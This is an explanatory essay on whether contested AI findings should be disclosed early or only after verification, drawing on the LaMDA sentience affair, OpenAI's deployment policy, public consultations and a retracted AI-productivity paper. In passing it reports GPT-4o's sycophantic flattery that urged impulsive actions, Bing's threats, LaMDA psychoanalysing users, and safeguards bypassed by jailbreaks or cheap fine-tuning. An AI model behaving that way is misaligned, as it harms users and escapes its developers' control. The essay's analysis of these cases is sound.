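# Disclosing contested AI findings early or only after verification

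## What is the choice, and how did the LaMDA case pose it?

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes reach a conclusion about a system that would matter a great deal if true but that other informed people do not believe. They must then decide whether to tell the public at once or wait until somebody has tested the claim. Waiting may mean that the public hears only after the important decisions have been made, but a claim announced early may be false, and false claims are hard to take back. The best-known example dates from June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that LaMDA, a chatbot Google had not released, was sentient, meaning able to feel and have experiences.

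A *contested finding* is a claim about an AI system, or one that an AI system produced, that informed people dispute and testing has not settled. *Verification* means testing by people able to show the claim wrong, ideally independent of whoever made it. A colleague's or manager's reaction to a transcript does not count as verification, whether they find it moving or silly. *Early disclosure* means telling the public before verification is complete.

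*Internal deployment* is the use of a system within a company, and *public deployment*, or release, makes the system available to people outside. Much of the argument for early disclosure depends on the period between the two, when outsiders might still influence what the company does. *Meaningful public feedback* is a response from outsiders that arrives while a decision is still open, is based on usable information and can change the decision. Complaints about a product already on sale come too late to affect its launch, and even a timely debate may be useless if nobody outside the company can check the claim being debated.

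Who is speaking also matters. A company controls its own systems, so it can commission tests, postpone a release while they run, and choose when to publish. It also has a financial stake in the answer. An insider (a current or former employee or contractor with non-public knowledge) may have seen the same evidence but, acting alone, usually cannot order a test or delay anything, and risks losing a job by speaking out. An outside researcher can publish freely and invite others to repeat the work, but only on systems outsiders can access. While a system remains in internal deployment, mostly only the company and insiders can report on it.

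### From bias tests to a claim of sentience

In 2021, Google presented LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a system for generating chatbots. It was built on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what words come next. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said that year that Google planned to embed LaMDA in everything from Search to Google Assistant, according to *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), the Washington Post article that made Lemoine's claim public. The public could therefore already know that LaMDA existed but could not try it.

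Lemoine had worked at Google since 2015, though never on the team that built LaMDA. He told Futurism in April 2023 that a safety effort in 2021 was assessing whether LaMDA was fit for use in products, and that for one quarter his job included looking for bias, one of many concerns. The method he described in Mind Matters News' *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?* (2024) was sensible and fairly ordinary. He would ask LaMDA to continue a story about a man applying for a bank loan, then change a detail such as the man's age or ethnicity and compare the new story with the first. He reported any problems to the developers, who could alter the training data or retrain the system.

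Religion was one of the topics in his work, and Lemoine, who is also a Christian mystic priest, kept talking to LaMDA about it out of personal interest. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he said in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot has a soul* (2022).

He gave differing accounts of what he did next. In an interview with Ruggiero (2023), in *How Do We Meet the AI Moment?*, he said he knew he might be seeing what he wanted to see, so he spent months trying to prove himself wrong. He said he ran experiments meant to show that the emotional language was playacting, that no cohesive personality lay behind it, and that the system did no complex reasoning, but none of them refuted the idea. In 2022, he had told Tiku that he first concluded, as a priest and not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and then tried to conduct experiments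 to prove it. Both accounts could be partly true. But someone who already believes a claim is poorly placed to test it, which is why verification should involve other people.

In April 2022 Lemoine shared *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), written with a colleague whose name he withheld, with Google executives. Its wording is more careful than its reputation suggests. Lemoine wrote of LaMDA's sentience, "We can't answer that question definitively at this point", and asked his employer to treat the question as a scientific one. Most of the document is an interview in which LaMDA's replies include claims to feel joy, loneliness and a deep fear of being turned off.

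Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, the company's head of Responsible Innovation, looked into the claim and dismissed it. A spokesman, Brian Gabriel, told Tiku that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and informed him that the evidence did not support them. Gabriel said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient "and lots of evidence against it", but his statement as printed in the Post does not give that evidence. Lemoine remembers a less scientific process, though there is only his word for it. In TechTarget's *Ex-Google engineer Blake Lemoine discusses sentient AI*, an interview from just after his dismissal, he said he had asked the head of Responsible Innovation what evidence would convince her, and that she answered that nothing would, because programs cannot be sentient.

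He then went outside Google, inviting a lawyer to talk to LaMDA and telling a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at the company. On 6 June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to an internal mailing list of 200 people under the subject line "LaMDA is sentient", but no one responded. The Post article appeared on 11 June, and he published the interview transcript online at about the same time.

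Some later reports, including Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, place Lemoine's suspension after his statements to the press. The Post article places it before publication, although Tiku had probably already visited his apartment to try the chatbot by the time he was suspended. Google dismissed him on 22 July, as Kantrowitz (2022) first reported in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient*. Google told Engadget that LaMDA had been through 11 distinct reviews, that Lemoine's claims were "wholly unfounded", that the company had worked for many months to clarify this with him, and that he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies.

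### What he had tested and what he had not

All of Lemoine's published evidence came through a chat window. The interview in the April report combines four conversations he had on 28 March 2022 and five that his colleague had on 30 March, all through an internal demonstration page. In a note on method, Lemoine disclosed that the page hid which underlying model was answering. He also disclosed that he and his colleague had cut the conversations for length, sometimes changed the order of exchanges, and reworded some of their own questions, marking where they did so. LaMDA's answers were verbatim, apart from some they had joined together. Colleagues could check everything against the full transcripts and Google's logs, but readers outside Google could not check the logs.

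Lemoine had not examined the system's internal workings. Discussing what happened when LaMDA claimed to be meditating, he told Michigan Public, "I've never had access to those parts of the system." LaMDA's output in the interview transcript included the claim that anyone who looked at its code would find variables tracking its emotions. Lemoine replied that the code was largely a neural network with billions of weights, and that if some of them did correspond to feelings, nobody knew how to find them. The interview included no other suggestion for a check beyond conversation, and this one was not pursued further.

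That leaves the conversation itself, but a system trained on human dialogue tends to continue whatever dialogue it is given. Near the start of the published interview, Lemoine tells LaMDA he is assuming it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA answers, "Absolutely." Lemoine later assured Ruggiero that he had not asked leading questions, but this one is hard to describe as anything else, even allowing that he marked it as edited.

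Lemoine's bias tests were better designed than his conversations about sentience, because in them he changed one detail and watched for a difference. A comparable test for sentience would repeat the same conversation on the assumption that LaMDA is an ordinary program, and Tiku more or less ran that test by accident. When she first asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had given her the robot she wanted. She then followed his advice on phrasing, and the dialogue flowed. His explanation may well be right, but it applies equally to the answers he got himself. If LaMDA's denial reflected only how Tiku approached the conversation, its claims to Lemoine are not much better as evidence.

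Most of the scientific criticism took this line. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tiku that people now had machines that "can mindlessly generate words" but had not learned to stop imagining a mind behind them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called the claim "nonsense on stilts" and, in his interview with Michigan Public, compared it to seeing a face in the moon. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team and used to introduce Lemoine to new colleagues as Google's conscience, read a shortened version of his document and saw a computer program. These are strong reasons to distrust what a chatbot says about itself, but they are general. Critics outside Google had to work from the transcript and their knowledge of similar models, because Google had not released LaMDA.

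Google also said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it appeared to be alive. This is some evidence that most people who used the system did not get that impression, but it is still a count of impressions. "Nobody else" may also be too strong, since Lemoine told TechTarget that his unnamed collaborator saw even more going on in LaMDA's predecessors than he did.

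According to Harrison Dupré, in *Fired Engineer Says He Begged Google to Test Whether Experimental AI Was Sentient*, Lemoine told the Guardian that for several weeks before going to the press he had repeatedly urged Google to run experiments on LaMDA's sentience, and that Google refused. Harrison Dupré adds that no such test exists. Lemoine had said much the same in a post quoted by the blog A Friendly Letter. He wrote that there was no scientific evidence either way because sentience had no accepted scientific definition, and that everyone involved, himself included, was relying on personal, spiritual or religious belief. This makes the LaMDA case an awkward model for the general problem, because waiting for verification is reasonable when a month of work could settle a claim, but for sentience in 2022 it would have meant waiting indefinitely.

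Some of Lemoine's claims could still be checked by ordinary means. In the post that A Friendly Letter quotes, he made one narrow scientific claim, that LaMDA was not the same kind of thing as language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. He also told Mind Matters News that LaMDA was "all of Google stitched together", a language model joined to the software behind Maps, YouTube and the web index. Google's engineers could have confirmed or denied this without any theory of consciousness, but an outside reader in June 2022 had no way to check it.

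Lemoine expressed different degrees of certainty at different times. The April report left open whether LaMDA was sentient. In June, the subject line of his email said that it was, and he told the Post, "I know a person when I talk to it." After his dismissal, he told TechTarget that sentience was a "working hypothesis" and that his evidence was "non-conclusive" but good enough to have senior researchers study the question further. This last description fits his evidence best, but most of the public encountered the more confident claim he made in June.

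### Two claims, one of which could survive the other

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google followed in 2023 with Bard, a chatbot that ran on what Pichai called a lightweight version of LaMDA (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *A.I. needs 'a new space in our world,' says fired Google engineer*). Lemoine told Futurism that Google had nearly released something similar in the autumn of 2022 and dropped it "in part because of some of the safety concerns I raised". But he had told TechTarget that he was never in the executive meetings where the high-level decisions were made, so he was badly placed to know the reasons for them. In the same interview, he credited Google's added caution to the data he had handed over. If he is right, that supports internal reporting but is little evidence of whether going to the newspapers achieved anything.

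Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was sentient, and also that the public should know what kinds of systems companies are building and have a say in them. By the time he spoke to the Guardian, he was leading with the second claim. He asked whether being right or wrong about LaMDA would "change anything about the public safety concerns I'm raising". Harrison Dupré suspected him of rewriting his earlier position. His emphasis had certainly changed, but he had already made the argument in the original Post article, which quotes him as saying that "maybe us at Google shouldn't be the ones making all the choices". His reasoning about timing, that people cannot help regulate what they do not know exists, is part of the same argument.

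Lemoine gave Mind Matters News two reasons for releasing a document marked confidential, and only the second does not depend on LaMDA being sentient. The first was that once people begin to create intelligent entities, it is "no longer a private decision". Someone who thinks LaMDA was an elaborate text predictor can dismiss this. The second was that LaMDA would have a dramatic effect on society, and that Google should not have a monopoly on deciding how such systems fit into it. This applies to any chatbot convincing enough to change how people behave. Even if LaMDA was not sentient, it had persuaded an experienced Google tester that it was, and Mitchell, who rejected his conclusion entirely, told the Post she was "really concerned" about what that illusion would do to people as it spread. Lemoine could have reported this effect on people without claiming to know whether LaMDA felt anything.

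## Is public input lost once an AI system is deployed?

Lemoine argues that people cannot help regulate what they do not know exists. If he is right, insiders have a strong reason to speak early. A company knows about a new system before anyone outside does, and during that period it settles the design, prepares its public statements, and may lobby over the rules that will apply. Release then brings users, revenue and other businesses that depend on the system, which all make it harder to change course. On this argument, by the time the public can respond, the company has already made the decisions that people might have wanted to influence.

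Lemoine called the gap a "lag time" when he spoke to Futurism in April 2023. He said he had already seen, inside Google, everything that had come out in the previous 12 months. By the time the public learns of a product, he said, the company has vetted its PR story, consulted its lawyers and "potentially lobbied regulators". He especially disliked companies bargaining over laws for technology that regulators do not yet know exists, because the regulators cannot tell how the clauses will work in practice. He gave no example, so his claim about lobbying rests on his general impression of the industry.

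The argument also depends on Google having used the time for something more sinister than he described. The delay kept the public out, but it also gave Google time for testing. He said Google had been able to release something like Bard for more than two years, and had spent those years trying to get the system to make up fewer things and show less racial, gender and political bias.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time people are using it widely and can see its effects, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

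Systems are hard to change late, which supports the lost-input argument, but people who hear about a system early may have to form a view on effects that nobody can yet predict, which counts against it. A contested finding is often a claim about exactly those effects. Collingridge's answer was trial and error, with small steps, flexible designs and decisions spread among many people, so that mistakes come to light while they are still easy to correct.

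### The case for releasing in order to learn

OpenAI has a policy of *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of gradually more capable systems and learning from what people do with each one. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023, argues that planning in a vacuum is very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. (OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) It also argues that a gradual transition lets people "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of AI and work out collectively what they want "while the stakes are relatively low".

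OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that the company can learn only so much in a laboratory and cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its products. It also claims that first-hand experience brought outsiders into the conversation more effectively than discussion alone would have. If people can judge only what they have used, useful public input begins at deployment.

The LaMDA affair gives this some support. In June 2022, most people had only Lemoine's edited transcript to argue about. After ChatGPT came out that November, anybody who wondered whether a chatbot had feelings could ask it, rephrase the question and see the answer change. This doesn't settle whether a chatbot is sentient, but it teaches people how much the answer depends on how the question is worded. Readers of the transcript had to rely on critics to tell them that.

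OpenAI later made a stronger claim in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It said that it once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, and so at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of malicious use. It now expects a continuous series of improvements, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who was closely involved in the GPT-2 decision, disputed this history. He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was already iterative deployment (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, a company can learn from use without giving a system to everybody at once.

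An opinion article in The Hill, a Washington political newspaper, attacked the policy by imagining a drug company that sold a medicine with known safety problems and called this gradual iterative deployment. The writer argued that nobody would accept this, because drug companies have to make a case for safety and effectiveness before general sale. The comparison is partly fair. Drug companies do learn from giving people their drugs, but they do it first in controlled trials, where they can contain harm and deal with it quickly. However, some effects of a chatbot, such as how attached people become to it, may not show up in a small trial.

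Some people who want much earlier control of AI agree with OpenAI that laboratory tests miss things. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites threats made by Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the single day it took people to get around ChatGPT's safety precautions. OpenAI treats such surprises as a reason to release systems and learn, while the think tank treats them as a reason for governments to decide which systems are too risky to develop. The two sides disagree mainly about how bad the surprises could be.

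OpenAI has acknowledged that the balance of benefits and harms of deployment could shift, in which case it would significantly change its plans, and that it might restrict a risky model to trusted users. It has also called for "public consultation for major decisions". But iterative deployment itself gives the public a say only over systems the company has already chosen to build and release.

### What users changed after release

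A 2025 update to ChatGPT shows how much users can change a deployed AI system, and how quickly. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out a version of its GPT-4o model that was noticeably more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

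This is clear evidence that a company can undo a change in behaviour within days, at least when it runs the model on its own computers and agrees that something is wrong. It also suggests that OpenAI was right about the limits of testing. Its standard evaluations had generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to weigh these impressions against favourable measurements and a small group of users who seemed to like the new version. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers' doubts were a small-scale contested finding, and a test designed for sycophancy might have settled the matter privately. Instead, the public tested the update without knowing it, because OpenAI had expected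 the change to be subtle and did not proactively announce it.

User ratings may also have helped to cause the flattery. The update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give to answers, and OpenAI thought this had probably pushed the model towards agreeableness. Users approved of the new version in the trial before helping to get it withdrawn, so a company can receive a lot of feedback and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

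A decision can stay open after release, but some of the people it affects may already have come to harm. Restoring the old model did not undo whatever people had done on the new one's encouragement, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Lemoine had worried about something similar at Google. He told Futurism that LaMDA's developers had trained it to help people with their needs, and that it had interpreted this as an instruction to psychoanalyse them, which he considered inherently dangerous. He said he had raised this concern with Google, and he connected it with the recent suicide of a Belgian man after a conversation with an AI system.

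In August 2025 users protested a different kind of change, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model would return. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reported his admission that the company had underestimated how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them. OpenAI (2026) said the complaints had also directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

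So public input after release reversed OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-4o in about a week. But the people complaining wanted to keep the model because deployment had given them time to grow attached to it, so Collingridge's point about entrenchment applies here too. Someone who thought OpenAI should withdraw GPT-4o because vulnerable people were relying on it would have found that the loudest public feedback opposed withdrawal. That feedback also came from what OpenAI described as a subset of its paying users.

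The influence did not last. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to VentureBeat, Altman had promised plenty of notice if the model was ever removed again, and users got 15 days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another revolt, but this time the company went ahead with the retirement. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If ChatGPT had no more users than in the previous April, that would be around half a million people. They probably had less leverage than in August, because the vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2.

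OpenAI could reverse itself in April and August because it still controlled the model. A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its output. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers and share copies, which the developer cannot recall. The model's safeguards are no longer secure either. According to the Centre for Future Generations, researchers have bypassed safety mechanisms by training the models further on just a few examples, which may cost as little as $200. A developer that learns of a serious problem after publishing the weights can fix its next model, but not the copies already in circulation.

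### Asking people beforehand

If late input has these limits, the obvious alternative is to ask people earlier. Wilsdon and Willis (2004) made a well-known argument for this in *See-through Science*, a pamphlet for the British think tank Demos. They described how scientists in Britain had first responded to public distrust by trying to educate people, because they assumed distrust came from ignorance. From about 2000 the scientists turned to dialogue, with consultations, focus groups and citizens' juries. Wilsdon and Willis thought this was progress, but that its link to what scientists did was still "fuzzy and unclear". They wanted engagement to move *upstream*, to a stage early enough to affect the direction of the work.

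They also thought that debates about risk left out much of what people wanted to know about a new technology, such as who owns it, who benefits from it and what it is for. This is a good objection to the idea that people can judge only what they have used. Someone who has never used a chatbot can still have a view on whether one company should own it, though they would have to use it to find out whether its manner is irritating.

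Wilsdon and Willis's example of good practice was an inquiry into nanotechnology by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Its working group included an environmentalist, a social scientist and a consumer champion alongside professors and a senior industrialist. The group also consulted widely, ran workshops and published evidence on its website. Wilsdon and Willis credited it with a more cautious report that took social and ethical issues seriously. The report changed the advice scientists gave, but it does not show that laboratories changed what they did, and few of the people involved were ordinary members of the public. Demos itself sounded much less sure of upstream engagement in a later report, according to Soft Machines' *Uncertainties about public engagement*.

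Britain had already consulted the public directly in 2003, through a national debate called *GM Nation?* on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. The government sponsored the debate at arm's length and promised to take the findings into account before deciding, as Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues explain in their book on the exercise. The decision was still open, so the debate met the timing condition for meaningful public feedback.

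Anyone could join in. About 600 meetings took place in June and July, according to a BBC report reprinted by the campaign site GMWatch, and people sent in about 37,000 feedback forms, according to The Open University. The organisers gave each meeting a video, a CD-ROM and a workbook containing the form. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) reported that more than half of the participants said Britain should never introduce GM crops, and that attitudes hardened as people engaged more with the subject.

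People who spend an evening discussing GM crops are likely to have strong opinions about them already. The Agricultural Biotechnology Council, which represented GM companies, claimed that campaigning groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms. According to a press report preserved as Açık Radyo's *GM crops?*, the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this claim. The council's own chairman had sat on the steering group and recorded no dissent from its report.

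Better evidence on this comes from people who had not chosen to take part. The organisers set up ten small discussion groups that excluded anyone with significant prior knowledge of the controversy. Each group met at the beginning and end of the debate so that researchers could compare its views with those of the volunteers. Then, in the weeks after the meetings, the polling company MORI interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that some 85% thought too little was known about the long-term health effects of GM food, but 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries, and 44% saw possible benefits for the environment. The public seems to have been uneasy about GM crops, but less firmly opposed than the forms suggested.

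The debate's early timing gave people a chance to influence the government's decision, but nobody can show how much they did. In March 2004 the government approved one type of GM maize in principle, with conditions, and Bayer, the company behind it, abandoned the crop within weeks. The debate may have contributed to the conditions or to Bayer's reluctance, but ministers also had scientific trials to consider. Rowe et al. (2005), who helped evaluate *GM Nation?*, concluded that the benefits of public engagement are difficult to establish and that rigorous evaluations are rare.

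OpenAI ran a smaller, more structured consultation for *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States, all of whom could read English. OpenAI wanted to compare their preferences with its *Model Spec*, the document that describes how its models should behave, but did not ask them to read it. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings.

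OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. They differed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used these disagreements to identify possible changes. It adopted some, deferred others, and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. It did not go back to the participants to check that it had understood them.

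The 80% figure offers limited reassurance because it measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledged that this model had already learned from data about human preferences. More importantly, OpenAI chose the prompts, so participants could influence how its models discuss politics but could not raise whether it should build a more powerful one. ChatGPT was also already a mass product, so the survey was early only relative to the next edition of the Model Spec. In the same month, OpenAI restored subscribers' access to GPT-4o after angry, unsolicited complaints.

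### When delay keeps the public uninformed

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has raised a problem with holding back new systems until the public has had its say. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from AI Futures Notes in mid-2026, argues that a company that postpones release usually keeps using the system itself, including to develop the next one. The gap between what the company has and what the public has seen then grows, so people form their opinions from older, weaker models while the company makes decisions about systems they have never encountered.

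The post's main example is Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released to the public four months later. The author thought that Mythos did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training. The author also argued that giving access only to selected partners would lose most of the benefit, because broad public awareness depends on broad public use. The post recommended that a company not delay release unless it also slows development and internal deployment. The author preferred that companies publicly release models nearly able to automate AI research before using them for that research.

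The author concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, for instance by people seeking help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Release also lets competitors use a model for their own research or train new models on its output, which the author considers plausibly the biggest drawback. The author is "far from confident" about the policy conclusions, and the evidence is mostly reasoning about scenarios. The post has no data on whether officials or voters make better decisions after a release than before one.

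Still, the argument gives a good reason not to treat release as the moment when the public loses its influence. If a company already relies on a system internally, many of the important decisions go ahead whether or not it has released anything. Lemoine and the AI Futures author both worry about a period in which only the company knows what it has. Lemoine's remedy was to tell people about the system, and the author's is to let them use it. Telling people is quicker and does not give access to anyone who might misuse the system, but people then have to rely on a description they cannot check.

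### Which decisions stay open

How much the public loses by waiting therefore depends on which decision it wants to influence. A company can usually change a model's behaviour for as long as it hosts the model, as the April rollback showed. The same is true of price and terms of access. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, it also raised the limit on how often people could use GPT-5's reasoning mode. Safeguards can change too, and OpenAI said after April that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. But the company has to agree to any of these changes, and if people are getting hurt, delay lets the harm continue.

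Withdrawing a popular product is possible but much harder. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it under pressure, and needed another six months and two improved successors to remove it for good. Laws that a company helped write before anyone else understood the technology are similarly hard to undo, because legislators can amend them but may take years.

Public input can no longer change the decision to publish a model's weights once other people have copies. The chance to influence whether a system is built ends even earlier, before release. If a company builds a dangerous model, keeping it private is sensible but doesn't fully undo the decision to build it. The Centre for Future Generations points out that somebody may steal the model or release it by accident, and cites the unintended release of Meta's language model LLaMA as a case where something like this has already happened.

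Lemoine made both kinds of claim about LaMDA. He warned that it had taken to psychoanalysing people, a behaviour Google could have kept correcting after release. He also believed it was sentient, which bore on whether anyone should build such a system at all. By 2023 he was inclined to put human-like AI "on the shelf for like, 30 years", but Google had already built LaMDA when he went to the press in June 2022.

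## What does it cost to publish a claim that is not yet verified?

Arguments for speaking early usually assume the warning is true. Someone with a contested finding doesn't know that yet, so they also have to consider what happens if they publish it and it is false.

People who would rather wait for verification have four worries. Officials, companies or ordinary people may act on a claim that turns out to be false. Some people may keep believing it after a correction. The public may take the next warning less seriously, even if it is true. And debate over a weak claim may take attention away from better evidence. The research on corrections is fairly good, but much of what people say about lost attention is guesswork.

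### Acting on a false claim

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper on AI and scientific discovery as a *preprint*, meaning that he put it online before other specialists had reviewed it for a journal. The paper described a trial in which 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company received an AI tool for suggesting new materials. According to the blog post *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, the paper claimed that the tool increased materials discoveries by 44%, patents by 39% and prototypes by 17%. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, called the paper "fantastic", and his prominent colleague David Autor said he was "floored".

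Congressional testimony cited the paper the month it appeared, and the journal Nature highlighted it weeks later, according to Dugan and Lahart's Wall Street Journal investigation, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*. Then Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, read the paper. He thought the technology sounded too good for its supposed date and wondered why a company with such a valuable tool would keep quiet about it. On 5 January 2025 he wrote to Autor and Acemoglu, who took the case to MIT's discipline committee in February.

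MIT disavowed the paper on 16 May. *Assuring an accurate research record* (MIT, 2025) says the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Elkan could think of only two American materials companies with enough scientists for the experiment, Corning and 3M. Both told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run it or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them.

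People kept citing the paper during the more than four months between Elkan's email and MIT's announcement. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, dated 27 March, and a European Central Bank publication dated 1 April. Both referred to the paper when MIT was still examining it privately or had already finished. Elkan's suspicion was itself a contested finding at first, and the professors had good reasons to investigate before accusing a student in public, but waiting left other people relying on the paper.

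It is harder to show that anybody made a worse decision because of the paper. Acemoglu and Autor said only that it was affecting "discussions and projections" about AI and science. The case is also a poor guide to how often early claims are wrong, because Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the whole study, which is rare. It does show how widely an unverified claim can spread when respected people praise it and it offers precise numbers on a subject where data are scarce.

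Medicine provides a clearer example of harm. *Preprinting in AI Ethics*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes a preprint suggesting that the drug ivermectin might work against COVID-19. Doctors gave it to patients without adequate evidence, and according to the article, later research found it ineffective and harmful. But early publication can also be useful, according to the article, because the alternative to uncertain knowledge in an emergency may be no knowledge at all, and a preprint can help people who treat it with caution.

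### Publishing because policy might move first

A researcher may accept these risks because she thinks a decision is coming soon. Nataliya Kosmyna, a research scientist at the MIT Media Lab, gave this reason for releasing a study of ChatGPT and essay writing in June 2025, the first paper she had released before peer review. She had submitted it for review, but that can take eight months or more, and she feared that within six to eight months some policymaker would decide, "let's do GPT kindergarten" (Chow, 2025, *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills*, TIME).

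Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays in three groups. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google's search engine and the third had no tools. Participants had 20 minutes for each essay, and the researchers recorded their brain activity through sensors on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Participants stayed in the same group for three sessions. In a fourth, those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had used no tools could use ChatGPT. Only 18 of the 54 completed the fourth session.

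The ChatGPT group had the lowest brain engagement, and by the third essay many were having the chatbot do almost all the work. When they had to rewrite an earlier essay unaided, they remembered little of it and showed weaker activity in two frequency bands. The people who switched to ChatGPT after writing unaided did well, and their brain connectivity rose. Chow took this as a hopeful sign that AI could help people learn if they used it properly.

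In January 2026 other researchers published a critique, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, mainly objecting that the sample was small for the number of comparisons. An EEG study can compare many parts of the brain across several frequency bands. If researchers make 1,000 comparisons where there is no real difference and don't correct for the number of comparisons, about 50 will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A small sample makes real differences harder to detect, so chance results make up a larger share of those that pass. The critics also found problems with the EEG analysis and too little detail about the methods for others to judge whether they could reproduce the study. The preprint reported in one place that people moving from ChatGPT to unaided writing quoted more correctly than people moving the other way, and in another place the opposite.

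A good peer reviewer might have caught problems like these. The problems don't show that ChatGPT is harmless to learning, and Kosmyna was careful about her findings. Asked about long-term effects and other uses of AI, she told Scientific American, "We don't have any of these answers in this paper" (*Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*).

Her reason for hurrying is harder to defend. Her participants were adults aged 18 to 39 writing essays, so even with strong statistics the study could offer little evidence about kindergarten. She wanted to head off something a policymaker might do, but she did not point to any actual plan that was about to go ahead. Publishing early to influence a decision makes most sense when a specific decision is pending and the finding bears directly on it.

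One way to estimate how often verification changes a claim is to compare preprints with the versions that journals later publish. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley et al., 2022) did this for biomedical preprints from early 2020. The conclusions in the abstract changed noticeably for 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others, and most of those changes did not alter the paper's basic message. This is reassuring about ordinary preprints, but the comparison leaves out every preprint that no journal had published by the time of the study, and one would expect more bad preprints in that group. Biomedical papers may also be a poor guide to claims about AI, particularly those made in a newspaper or social media post without a paper.

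### Belief after a correction

People can keep using a claim in their reasoning after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message reported that a closet held oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later correction said the closet had been empty. Many people remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when explaining details such as the smoke. The effect was weaker when the correction came with another explanation for the fire.

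In disavowing the paper, MIT told people to stop relying on Toner-Rodgers's figures, but it could not tell them how much AI really helps scientists who look for new materials. Under the LessWrong forum post *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, one commenter accepted that the paper was fraudulent but still didn't find the direction and size of its results implausible. This is only one person, who had never read the paper. But they wrote that companies in the field had reported similar benefits for years, which is a reason independent of the paper, so a belief that survives a correction is not always an error.

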